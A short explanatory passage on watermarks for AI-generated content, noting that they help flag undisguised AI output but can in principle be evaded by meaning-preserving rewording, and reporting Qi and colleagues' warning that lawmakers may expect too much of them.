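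The same conflict arises with watermarks, hidden signals that mark text or images as AI-generated. They can help people recognise AI-generated material when nobody is trying to hide its origin. But for any watermarked text, there is in theory another with the same meaning and no watermark, so an attacker who knows enough about the system can evade detection. Qi and colleagues warn that lawmakers may adopt watermarks to help people recognise AI-generated material and expect them to stop attackers as well.
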